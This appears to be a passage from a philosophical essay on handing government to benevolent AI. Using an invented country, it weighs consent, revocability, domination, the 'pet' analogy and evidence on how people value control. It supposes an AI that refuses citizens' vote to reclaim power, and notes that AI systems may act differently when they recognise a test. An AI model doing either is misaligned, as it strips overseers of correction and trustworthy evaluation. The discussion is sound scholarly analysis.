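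A supporter of handover can point out that nobody verifies presidents or generals to this standard. We accept weaker evidence about them because wrongly trusting them does less harm, since they serve for limited terms, grow old, and depend on people who can refuse to help.

Raz thought people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they would benefit from obeying it only by luck. Even if an AI company found good evidence that its AI was benevolent, everyone else might have to take its engineers' word for it, and the company would have a great deal to gain from being believed. At present even Anthropic makes no such claim. Amodei said in November that the company did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, which is a much smaller responsibility than running a country.

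### Could people consent to it?

A benevolent AI might still lack people's permission to govern. A referendum is the obvious way to ask for it. If 70% voted in favour, the other 30% would live under a ruler they had rejected. The losing voters in any election do too, but they normally get another chance a few years later.

The answer would also have to come from people who understood the question and had a real alternative. A voter who believed the other options were extinction or rule by a foreign power's AI might vote for handover the way someone gives a wallet to a robber. The AI could also distort the result if people relied on it for information. An honest AI would tell them the strongest arguments against putting it in charge, but to rely on what it said, they would already have to know it was honest.

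Any consent people give weakens over time. Seventy years after the vote, the youngest people who voted would be 88, and nearly everyone living under the arrangement would have had no part in choosing it. Human constitutions have the same problem, and amendments are the usual remedy.

### Could they withdraw it?

Mill argued that a person could not validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. An irrevocable handover to an AI would similarly give up the later freedom of a whole country, including people not yet born. Even unanimous consent would not answer this objection. Alexander's second and third proposals avoid it if the elections and overrides work, but his fifth does not.

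The ability to withdraw would also reduce the other two problems. People could accept weaker evidence of benevolence if they could undo a mistake, and each generation could give or refuse its own consent. Suppose a society under AI rule gives up 5 of its 130 units of welfare to train human planners and keep them in practice. Things still go wrong after 100 years on average, as before, but welfare is then zero only for the ten years people take to regain control. The long-run average is about 114, compared with 95 for the society that never delegated. On these invented figures, a welfarist should want AI rule that people can end.

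The exit is difficult to preserve. Spare planners cost money that rival countries might not spend, and a government that has not needed them for forty years will be tempted to cut them. A benevolent AI might also stop people from using the exit. Suppose Estmark's citizens vote to take back the health system, and the AI is 99% sure that this will cause patients to die. By the calculation above, it should defer only if the citizens are wrong less than 1% of the time, so an AI that cared only about their welfare would refuse.

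People could build an AI that gives power back on request even when it is sure they are making a mistake. Whenever the AI was right, people would die as a result of the mistake. But people would keep the final decision, so this would be a very large delegation of power rather than a handover.

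## What is wrong with being a well-kept pet?

A dog with a good owner has food, company and a vet, but no say in where it lives or whether it has puppies. Critics of benevolent rule by AI often argue that it would put people in the dog's position. Some people who expect such rule agree, and a few look forward to it.

### From Minsky to Musk

The comparison goes back at least to 1970, when *Life* magazine ran an article on Shakey, an early mobile robot. The article quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets" (quoted in Sparrow 2023, *Friendly AI will still be our master*). Minsky later complained that the article had misquoted him on another prediction, so these may not be his exact words.

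In 2015 Elon Musk told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, "We'll be like a pet labrador if we're lucky" (Motherboard). The media executive Ari Emanuel recalled Musk telling him "You're the dog to the AI", and Fortune (2024) quotes Emanuel as saying he didn't want to be a dog. Musk had recently repeated the Labrador line when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described the dispute over handing control to AI. "I don't want to be a Labrador," Sam Altman said that November, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak took the other side in 2015, saying that people want to be "the family pet" (Luck, 2024, *Freedom, AI and God*).

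In an October 2026 interview that Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) presents in Chinese, Musk also said he expected a superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. He wants to make AI curious about the universe, so that it values human civilisation as something worth studying. But curiosity is a weak guarantee of good treatment, since scientists have found chimpanzees fascinating and still kept them in laboratory cages.

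The pet comparison combines three claims: the keeper looks after people well, they cannot change how it treats them, and the good treatment lasts only as long as the keeper's goodwill. Sparrow thinks something would be wrong even if the keeper were so reliable that its goodwill would never run out.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. Pettit gives the example of a rider who lets a horse wander wherever it likes. The horse still isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment. In steps, the argument is:

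1. We should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
3. Anyone who could interfere in their choices at will dominates them, even without ever doing so.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in everyone's choices at will.
5. People would therefore be unfree under it, however well it treated them, so we should not want it to exist.

Most people accept the first step. The next two depend on Pettit's definition of freedom. Many people instead assume negative liberty, the view that people are free as long as nobody actually stops them. On that view, a dog is free as long as its owner lets it roam the house. Sparrow suspects that this view appeals to writers on friendly AI partly because their funders already have great power over the public. That might explain why people hold the view, but it doesn't show that it is false.

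Not every restriction is interference "at will." Pettit thinks a law can restrict citizens without dominating them if they can challenge it effectively. Sparrow adds that a government must give reasons its citizens accept, and must lose power if it can't. The citizens' ultimate check on the government is their ability to overthrow it.

This supports the fourth step. A friendly superintelligence might ask people what they wanted and listen carefully, but people still couldn't remove it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so people's only protection would be that it didn't want to hurt them.

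Luck compares AI to a flight. People board planes because a safe arrival is likely and a crash is not. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. If Sparrow's argument is right, life as a pet is like that hijacking. Luck notes that the analogy assumes the alternatives aren't worse.

### Would a good God dominate us too?

Luck replies by putting God in place of the superintelligence. God could also interfere in anyone's choices at will, so by the same reasoning we should not want God to exist. Many people do want God to exist, including some who don't believe in God. If they agree with Sparrow about AI, they need to find a relevant difference between God and a superintelligence.

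For this purpose Luck borrows a definition from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, whose God is all-powerful, all-knowing and free of irrational influences. Such a being would know the best thing to do and would do it, so it would also be perfectly good. Luck considers four possible differences:

- **Good motives.** God would interfere only for good reasons. But Sparrow has already rejected this defence of AI, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and Pettit counts paternalism as a clear case of domination.
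- **Consultation.** God might consider people's wishes before, for example, flooding the world. They still couldn't overthrow God if they disagreed.
- **Built-in goodness.** Sparrow doubts that a machine that was unable to want certain things would be a genuine agent. Luck answers that a decent person cannot form the wish to torture a child for fun, and is an agent all the same. God could not form any immoral wish.
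- **Equality.** Pettit's "eyeball test" asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Nobody could do that with a superintelligence, or with God.

None of these distinguishes God from a friendly AI. Luck adds a third case, a distant civilisation that could interfere on Earth and is good enough to do so only when it should. It would be odd to hope that no such civilisation existed.

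Some people would accept the conclusion about God. The writer Christopher Hitchens compared living under God to living in North Korea. For everyone else, the comparison with God suggests that domination by a perfectly good ruler might be acceptable, but it doesn't help them find one. Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and then convince everyone that they had succeeded. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

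Luck's own solution is to revise the first step: we should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate us for the right reasons. He imagines that humanity becomes decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one future, a friendly AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and the attack succeeds. In another, the AI can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although people in it are less free. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, though as little as possible, because children could not otherwise get the care and intimacy they need.

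Neither example supports much of what AI-run institutions do in Estmark. The aliens need protection from people, and even Mill would have allowed interference to prevent harm to others. An AI doesn't need the power to decide where hospitals go in order to stop a massacre. Parents' power normally ends when their children grow up, and Luck accepts that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are.

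### How much should freedom count?

The dispute depends mostly on the first step, which could mean either that no benefit could justify domination or that freedom is one important good among others. Gheaus's example of parents is a counterexample to the first reading, and Sparrow doesn't seem to believe it either, since he allows that in some circumstances we should agree to become an AI's pets. On the second reading, the argument shows that a friendly superintelligence would have a serious drawback, but nine more years of life might outweigh it.

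Luck concludes that if a friendly AI would be bad, this would not be because it reduced our freedom, provided it was the right kind of agent. That goes too far even by his own account, because he says the value of interfering must be weighed against the freedom people lose. A doctor may be justified in amputating a leg to save a patient, but the patient still loses a leg. A weaker version of Sparrow's argument therefore holds. Losing control would still be a loss even if there were no chance of institutions turning against people, but the argument doesn't establish how large that loss is.

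### Would enforceable limits remove domination?

Sparrow says people could stay free only if a friendly AI were unable to act against their interests. Whether that would be enough depends on what interference "at will" means, which Pettit has explained in two ways. In 1997 he wrote that power is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of those affected, as they judge them. An AI whose design forced it to track those interests would pass this test, even if nobody could switch it off. In 2012 he described the problem as interference that the person affected does not control. The same AI would fail this test, because its good behaviour would depend on its design and not on anything people could do.

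The later version handles change better. Suppose engineers built an AI to always serve the interests that Estmark's citizens had in year one. Forty years later, the citizens' grandchildren would live under rules that suited their grandparents, and they couldn't amend them. Limits on the AI remove domination only if people can set, enforce and revise them without its agreement, and people who can do all that also have effective control.

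Enforcement is the hardest part. Limits on a police force work because courts, journalists and other officers can act against it, and limits on a superintelligence would likewise need something of comparable strength behind them. The researcher Boaz Barak would have aligned AIs monitor the rest and keep any misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. This would require capping the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to do. Another possibility is to avoid building anything so powerful, which is the purpose of OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence.

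Either approach might restrain the AI but leave people subject to the companies. For example, Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* describes how Anthropic and a non-profit organisation brought together about 1,000 Americans to help update Claude's constitution, a document meant to guide the model's values. Anthropic chose to consult them, and it alone decided whether and how to use their input.

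The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, because a large enough group of citizens could always overpower the laws that protect a person. Pettit can reply that domination comes in degrees. A human majority has to organise itself, and some of its members will refuse to take part. A superintelligence might face neither obstacle. Limits on a superintelligence could therefore make people much freer, though not completely free.

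### Four other complaints

Domination isn't the only thing wrong with a pet's life, and ending it wouldn't solve the other problems.

| Complaint | What would help | Could people with full control still suffer from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill and maturity | Practice at decisions that matter | Yes |
| Loss of standing | Rights that people can enforce themselves | A minority could |
| Loss of purpose | Projects that need a person's own effort | Yes |
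| Control over reproduction and character | Limits on who may shape the next generation | Yes, if they allowed it |

Alexis de Tocqueville made the complaint about maturity in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He feared a vast, mild power that would look after citizens' pleasures and spare them the trouble of thinking. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, it would try to keep citizens children for good. A nation under it would become "a flock of timid and industrious animals", with the government as shepherd. Elections would not cure this, because citizens would stop being dependent only long enough to choose their master. Estmark's voters could regain all their influence over national policy and still have this problem. Tocqueville admired American town meetings and juries because they gave ordinary people regular practice in public affairs. The equivalent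 in Estmark might be letting each of the forty towns run its own hospital, even if the towns sometimes ran them badly.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a related worry, which he calls enfeeblement. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that civilisation has survived because each generation taught the next how to run it. If machines know how to do everything, people have little reason to spend years learning. He refers to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live in underground rooms, a machine supplies all their needs, and nobody knows how to repair it when it starts to fail. Russell thinks the solution is more likely to be cultural than technical, since people would have to go on valuing ability when they no longer needed it. Whether people lose skills this way is an empirical question, but a welfarist has reason to care about the loss if the machines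 might someday fail.

The complaint behind the eyeball test is that people lose standing. Sparrow expects people to pander to a powerful AI as dogs try to please their owners, and he notes that many women and employees already know what it is like to depend on somebody's mood. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei suggested that one possible future economy might have AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Mills adds that Amodei thought the basis for these decisions could come from human values. Even so, people whose income depended on an AI's judgement would have good reason to please it. They would not have that reason if they had a right to the same income and the AI could not withdraw it.

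Better treatment alone doesn't restore people's standing. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, writing in a personal capacity, considers a future in which machines run the economy and hold people in high regard. People might benefit enormously, but they would no longer have the leading role in the world. Musk has backed technology that would connect human brains to computers so that people could keep an advantage. This might restore standing to the people who had the technology, but leave everyone else ranked below both them and the machines.

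People could also govern themselves and still have nothing worthwhile to do. Bostrom examines this in *Deep Utopia* (2024). Machines would do people's jobs and might also make many leisure activities pointless. There is less reason to train at the gym if a pill keeps people fit, or to study if a device can put knowledge straight into the brain. One of his answers is that people can adopt goals that require their own effort, such as climbing to a summit on foot when a helicopter could take them there. Other people can supply such goals too, as when a child wants her father, and not a robot, to watch her play football. A benevolent AI could respect these goals without giving up any power.

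Finally, people decide which dogs breed, and over thousands of years they have made dogs friendlier than wolves. In his 2015 interview with Musk, Tyson suggested that computers could likewise breed docile humans (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like ‘labradors’*). Selection can work fast. In an experiment Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959, researchers bred only the tamest silver foxes. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were in the tamest class, eager for human company, and by the twentieth, 35% were.

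Ten human generations take around 250 years, so schools and broadcasters could change people's character much sooner than breeding could. People would then be content because somebody had made them so, and their approval would be no evidence that the arrangement was good. Limits on shaping people therefore have to come before an AI has produced citizens who don't want them.

### Pets with a say

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens of the communities they live in, and that animals can depend on humans and still have a say. A dog cannot follow a debate, but it has preferences and shows them, for instance by pulling towards one park rather than another. People who know the dog well can interpret those preferences, and institutions can represent them in city planning. Donaldson and Kymlicka draw on work about people with severe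 intellectual disabilities, who may need help to form and express their wishes but are still citizens.

If they are right, dependence isn't what is wrong with a pet's life. People could rely on AI for food, medicine and defence and still help make the rules, and being able to speak would give them an advantage over dogs. Minsky's remark conflates needing a keeper with having no influence over one.

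Other people can protect a dog from its owner. If the owner beats it, a neighbour can call the police and a court can take the dog away. If a single superintelligence ruled humanity, there would be no outsider to step in. Even if AI interpreters reported people's wishes to it perfectly, it could ignore them.

*Zoopolis* also contains a better comparison for Estmark. Donaldson and Kymlicka use "liminal" for animals, such as pigeons and squirrels, that live among people without being pets. Pigeons benefit from a city's ledges and leftovers, but nobody runs the city for them. Estmark's citizens also benefit from institutions that no single owner directs. Pettit defines domination as requiring somebody who could interfere at will. The insurer's board has that kind of power over hospital contracts, but nobody has it over the whole country. Sparrow's argument therefore applies better to a handover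 to one superintelligence than to gradual disempowerment like Estmark's.

### Can personal freedom replace collective control?

The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a much more attractive life among superior machines. His Culture, which first appeared in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), is a galactic civilisation run largely by artificial Minds. Its human citizens don't need money or jobs, can change their bodies and their sex, live for centuries, and can go almost anywhere. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom similarly assumes that political problems have been solved, so that he can ask how people might live well with almost unlimited choices. Calling such people pets seems unfair, because owners don't give pets this much freedom to choose how they live or where they go.

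Each of them would also give up very little influence in exchange. Suppose four million people voted in Estmark and elections decided everything. Even if everyone else voted by tossing a coin, one person's vote would have only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of settling the result. If the electorate leaned even slightly to one side, the chance would be practically zero. A citizen who swapped her vote for complete freedom over her body, home, work and travel might reasonably think she had gained.

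But her freedom would depend on rules. If nobody outside the institutions could change those rules, she would keep her freedom only as long as the institutions allowed. In Banks's novel *The Player of Games* (1988), the hero has every personal freedom the Culture offers, yet a drone blackmails him into a mission against a hostile empire. He learns only later how far the machines have manipulated him.

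People also have many aims they can't achieve alone. Someone can choose her doctor, but she can't decide alone whether her town has a hospital, her language is still taught in schools or her country goes to war. Citizens of a free country can achieve such aims together, though each has only a tiny share of the influence. Without collective control, they have to hope that the institutions' aims match theirs.

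Banks provided for this in two ways. His 1994 essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* describes a society in which anyone can propose a referendum on any issue and every citizen has one vote. How much control this gives people depends on whether the Minds would obey a vote they thought mistaken. People can also leave the Culture. During its war with the Idirans, a pacifist faction broke away and lived by its own rules.

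People who are free to leave can gain collective control on a smaller scale if they can leave together and take enough with them to live on. This is easier when there is a galaxy to settle than in a country the size of Estmark. The residents of one of the forty towns could hire their own doctors if they had the money, but they would still need the bank's lending system to refinance the building.

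## How much do people value control when they are comfortable?

On a desire theory of welfare, how badly Estmark's people have fared depends on how much they mind losing control. Asking people whether they value control tells us little, because they can say yes without giving anything up. Economists have therefore studied what people will give up to keep control, and psychologists have studied what happens when comfortable people are given a little more of it. Conversations with AI systems also provide evidence of how people rate a system that makes decisions for them.

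### What people pay to rely on themselves

Someone who insists on driving may like being in charge, or may just think she drives better than her husband. An experimenter has to separate these motives to measure how much people value control itself. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a quiz to do this in *The Control Premium*.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) describe the design in an earlier version of the paper. The participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, previewed questions from their own quiz and from an anonymous partner's. For each question they estimated the chance of a correct answer, and they could earn money by estimating honestly. They learned only afterward that they would choose between pairs of bets. One bet paid $20 if the participant answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different question correctly.

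Suppose a participant had put her own chance at 60% and her partner's at 65%. Betting on herself would cost her $1 in expected winnings (5% of $20). Overconfidence can't explain that choice, because her 60% estimate already includes any overconfidence. Caution about risk can't explain it either, since both bets pay $20 or nothing.

If participants had always followed their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to do it.

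The 2012 version reports a smaller gap but shows where it came from. In the table below, the last column is the difference between what people did and what their own estimates favoured. The middle row is the total minus the close calls.

| Choices | Bet on themselves | Favoured by their own estimates | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances within 10 points of each other (234) | 65.8% | 53.8% | 12.0 |
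| All others (579) | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.2 |
| Total (813) | 59.9% | 56.3% | 3.6 |

Nearly all of the gap came from choices where the two chances of winning were close. When they differed by more than 20 points, participants almost always took the better bet, whoever it depended on.

People also varied widely around this average. Of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule, 18 knowingly gave up expected winnings to rely on themselves, about $3 on average, and six gave up winnings to avoid relying on themselves. The other 45 did neither. Of these, 26 faced at least one exact tie in expected winnings, and 19 of the 26 bet on themselves in every tie. Many people seem to want control when it is free but not enough to pay for it. Similarly, people may prefer real votes when choosing between two otherwise identical Estmarks, but be unwilling to give anything up for them.

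If Estmark could hold a referendum on buying back control, the result would depend on what the middle voter would pay, not on the average. On this count, the middle participant paid nothing. A looser count, which estimates what people might have paid if they had faced other bets, puts 45 of 68 participants above zero, so the middle voter might pay something.

People may also have bet on themselves because they knew their own abilities better than a stranger's. Owens and colleagues tested this by telling some participants more about their partners, including a score from a practice quiz. In the group that learned most, the overall gap shrank to just 0.4 points, but the average price per person rose. A few participants who repeatedly bet against themselves account for much of this contradiction. The group had only 26 people, so the test is inconclusive.

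### Paying for the right to decide

The quiz measures something slightly different from what Estmark's voters lost. Each participant chose the bet herself either way, so she paid for a result that depended on her own performance. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied the right to decide in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

Their method first finds the point at which a participant is just willing to hand a decision to somebody else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a 60% chance of a prize if she keeps the decision, and that she would hand it over only if the other person's efforts raised her chance to at least 70%. She is then indifferent between deciding for herself at 60% and letting the other person decide at 70%.

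Later, the researchers offer her the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision attached, and find the smallest certain payment she would take in place of each. If she values the 60% lottery at $12 and the 70% lottery at $14, the right to decide was worth $2 to her. Her attitude to risk and her liking for money affect both valuations, so the right itself is the most likely explanation of the gap.

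Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond what the rights earned them. This is good evidence that the wish to decide is common. It is also stronger evidence than the quiz against welfarists who leave control out of welfare, because participants gave up better prospects for the right to choose.

But a country decides as a group, and groups may value control differently from individuals. When researchers ran a similar experiment with teams, those that reached decisions smoothly valued the right to decide much less than individuals did, often at zero or less, while teams that quarrelled valued it very highly. If electorates are like teams, Estmark's people might hardly miss their influence in years when they agree, but miss it badly when they are divided. The AI systems could then reduce the demand for control by proposing policies that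 nobody argues about.

### From $20 to a country

The 8% to 15% range gives different answers for Estmark depending on what we take a percentage of. Fifteen per cent of a 90-year life is 13.5 years, so people would be more than willing to give up all nine extra years to get control back. If we take 15% of the nine extra years instead, they would give up only about 16 months, and would keep the AI-run institutions if regaining control meant losing more than that. The experiments give us no reason to prefer either calculation.

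Small stakes in the laboratory could lead us to overestimate or underestimate how much people value control. A student might give up a dollar for the pleasure of relying on herself, but not a year's salary. But she also has less reason to care who answers a quiz question than who decides whether her town has a hospital. The consequences in the laboratory ended when she collected her money, whereas a country that gives up control may not be able to regain it.

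Participants were also buying much more complete control than any voter has. A participant who bet on herself settled the result with her own answer, while a single voter almost never decides an outcome. We can therefore learn little about the value of collective control from the price participants put on personal control, because none of them could buy the collective kind.

People may be satisfied with very little influence. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), who found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly influence the prediction. A preference for authorship, the wish to have contributed to the result, could explain this.

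Citizens of Estmark already have something like that small effect, since their vote moves the chance of a policy by two percentage points. They might find this enough, particularly if they never saw the number. A welfarist could then say that their wish has been met. A supporter of control would answer that if two percentage points can satisfy the wish, it is a poor guide to whether people can correct their institutions. That answer seems right.

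The same paper cites Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), who found that people prefer others not to affect their payoff. People who dislike interference in this way would object to a superintelligence that overruled them. In Estmark nobody in particular interferes, so someone who objected only to interference might not notice that they had lost anything.

### Houseplants in a nursing home

Control might make people better off even if they would not pay for it. Nursing homes are a reasonable place to test this, because residents already have food, warmth and medical care, and staff make most of the decisions.

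The best-known experiment of this kind is Langer and Rodin (1976), *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*. It started from the idea that nursing home residents were frail partly because they had nothing left to decide. The experiment took place in Hamden, Connecticut, in 1973, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. The home's administrator held a meeting on each of two floors, stressing the residents' responsibility for themselves on the fourth floor and the staff's responsibility for them on the second.

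According to The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants*, two groups of residents received houseplants. One group had to look after their own, while nurses watered the other group's. Eighteen months later, both the residents and the nurses reported that those who had cared for their plants were happier and more engaged, and fewer of them had died.

That result isn't very reliable, though it would otherwise be striking evidence that a little control can prolong the lives of people who already have everything else. James Coyne, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, attacked it in McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* as a product of a period when flashy results from small samples and loose controls were popular. A later correction to the follow-up described the difference in deaths as "only marginally significant" and called for a more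 cautious reading.

The Skeptic reports that 91 residents took part, while McKnight's reports 45. The two figures are probably consistent, since the World Database of Happiness records 45 respondents and 51% non-response, and 45 is about 49% of 91. If so, some of the findings come from only about half of the eligible residents.

With groups of about 45, only a very large difference in deaths could be distinguished from chance. If a quarter of all the residents had died, the two death rates would need to differ by around 18 percentage points, for instance 16% on one floor and 34% on the other. The researchers also randomly assigned the messages to whole floors rather than to individual residents. Residents on the same floor shared nurses, visitors' habits and infections, so the experiment in effect compared two floors. One unusually good nurse on the fourth floor could have produced the whole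 result.

Even if the benefit was real, it came from responsibility for a plant and some choices about how residents spent their own days. They gained no power over the home's budget, staff or rules, and the administrator who announced their new responsibilities could have withdrawn them at the next meeting. Estmark's citizens already have far more personal choice than these residents did. The experiment would therefore support a warning against AI systems that take over people's daily lives, but it gives almost no support to the claim that people become unhappy or unwell when they can't change a health ministry.

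### Handing decisions to a chatbot

Users of AI assistants hand over decisions voluntarily and in private, and they can take them back at any time. Nursing-home residents, by contrast, had little choice about who ran their lives, and participants in experiments make decisions while a researcher watches.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, the researchers mostly looked for conversations that could lead to disempowerment.

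Claude models did the rating so that no one had to read private conversations. The ratings ran from none to severe. Severe cases included confirming that a user was the target of a government plot and systematically making a user's moral judgements for her.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases each day. These rates are approximate. When Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against people's, more than 95% came within one level, but the scale has only four levels.

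About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, as did about 5% of those about health and about 5% of those about society and culture. For software, which made up around 40% of use, the share was fewer than 1%. Users seem to hand over their judgement most often in personal matters such as relationships, where Raz's exception to deferring to a wiser authority is most plausible.

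In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were attracted to. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. The users mostly sent what it wrote and came back for the next message. People who asked for moral verdicts, such as on a partner or a quarrel, rarely disagreed with the answer.

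Nobody had taken these decisions from them. This looks like gradual disempowerment on the scale of one person. Sharma and colleagues suggest how it could spread to institutions. AI systems will probably work alongside people before competing with them directly, and these mixed teams may outperform people working alone. If a team's output reflects the AI's values more than the person's, important work could drift away from what people value while people still appear to be doing it.

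### Do users like it?

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment more often than conversations in general. This held for all three kinds of risk: to people's beliefs, value judgements and actions.

The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Approval fell well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. Many of these conversations included regret. For example, some people sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average, presumably because they still believed it.

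So a user can rate the same act of handing over a decision well at first and badly later, once they know more. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats satisfaction as a sign that people have lost nothing they care about. It is also a problem for companies, because training AI systems on immediate ratings may reward conversations that users would later regret.

Sharma and colleagues tested a milder version of that worry. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision or confirm a doubtful belief, and collected 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers rated highest by a preference model, a system that is trained to predict which answers people would prefer and that companies use to train other models. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as randomly chosen ones, so the preference model did little to discourage such answers, though it did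 not favour them either.

The ratings can be explained without assuming that people enjoy giving up control. Only some users rate their conversations, and they may differ from the rest. A rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have been pleased with something else in it. Many of the risky conversations also contained flattery, and people like to hear that they are right. A complete script is also more help than a question about one's own values. Sharma and colleagues leave open both that short-term ratings are a poor guide and that many people do want to defer.

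The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It rose within the riskiest subjects too, so a shift in what people discussed can't explain the whole increase. But users may have grown more trusting or more willing to talk about their troubles, and different people may have begun to leave ratings. The figures therefore don't show that the average user was giving up more decisions.

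Even the pleasure may do people little lasting good. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025, one led by Kirk and the other by Luettgau, of people who used AI over a sustained period. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological and social health or well-being. Unlike Estmark's people, these users did not trade control for better lives, and some may have given up a little control without living any better.

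### What a contented answer means

Someone in Estmark could understand exactly how her country works, hold values that are her own and act on them every day. She would pass every test that Sharma and colleagues apply, yet she could still be unable to keep a hospital open. They acknowledge that a person can be empowered in their sense while the world fails to match her values. However, she would be mistaken about something important if she believed that her vote had decided national policy, which is probably the most comfortable belief in Estmark.

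The same distinction applies to skills. Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowering. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. The loss matters if people need the skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. Most citizens can do without knowing how to plan a health service, but the country needs some people who know how, as the retirement of Estmark's planners showed. A citizen who never wanted that knowledge might not mind its disappearance, and we couldn't tell from her contentment whether the country could still do without its AI systems.

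Users' regret makes the Claude ratings easier to interpret. A user who sends a message in someone else's words may see it fail, and can compare it with what she would have written. People in Estmark rarely get to make such a comparison. Closing the hospitals saved lives, incomes kept rising, and nobody saw the country that voters would have built. By year twenty, the youngest adults have never lived in a country where votes changed much, so they have no earlier judgement to return to.

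If 90% of Estmark's citizens said they were happy with how things are decided, some might have weighed control against nine more years of life and chosen the years. Others might have grown used to having less control, as Sen's beggars grew used to poverty, or might know too little about the alternative to want it. Only the first group could be giving informed endorsement.

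## Which observations would settle the disagreement, and what would remain?

Two people may disagree about Estmark because they expect different things to happen there, or because they expect the same things but value them differently. Evidence can settle only the first kind of disagreement.

The dispute involves three questions of fact: whether people have lost effective control for good or could get it back, whether welfare will last, and whether people would approve of the arrangement if they understood it and knew the alternatives. It also involves a question of value, whether control matters independently of these facts.

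Some answers to the factual questions would end the argument. If Estmark's people could regain control within a year or two, opponents of the arrangement would have much less to object to. If welfare were going to collapse, or if informed citizens hated the arrangement, many welfarists would oppose it too.

The three yes-or-no questions are whether control is gone, whether welfare will last and whether informed people approve. Only one of the eight possible combinations of answers, yes to all three, leaves the value question as the only thing left to dispute. Five tests would help establish whether Estmark is in that position.

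### Changing a mandate

The most direct way to find out whether people have effective control is to change what they ask for and see whether anything happens. Suppose Estmark has 40 regional health agencies, all mandated to keep death rates as low as possible. Parliament picks 20 of them by lot and tells them to put a hospital within half an hour of every home. Researchers then count how many agencies in each group have met that standard. They wait three years to do this because the vote against the hospital closures also seemed to work at first.

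If 14 of the 20 agencies with the new mandate met the target, and only 4 of the other 20 did, the simple measure of control would be 0.50, as it was in Estmark at the start. If 4 in each group met it, the mandate would have made no visible difference. The lottery spreads the easy regions across both groups. Without a comparison group, parliament could take credit for hospitals that would have stayed open anyway.

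When conduct doesn't follow a mandate, it helps to know why. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, say that people are in control if they can choose realistic goals that aren't bound to be met anyway, and can count on reaching them. They think this requires four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them later
- a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening
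- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- parts whose goals fit together

Estmark's voters set a goal for their hospitals, and parliament intervened. But parliament had only one law to use against an insurer, a bank and a hospital group, and none of their AI systems had a goal that fitted the voters'. Later tests could change these conditions one at a time, for instance by giving the bank's system the same mandate as the health agencies.

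The mandate test can make control look better than it is. Institutions may obey on small matters but not large ones, and officials will prefer to test the small ones because an experiment with hospitals could kill people. AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy lists the ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, among those that could contribute to a loss of control.

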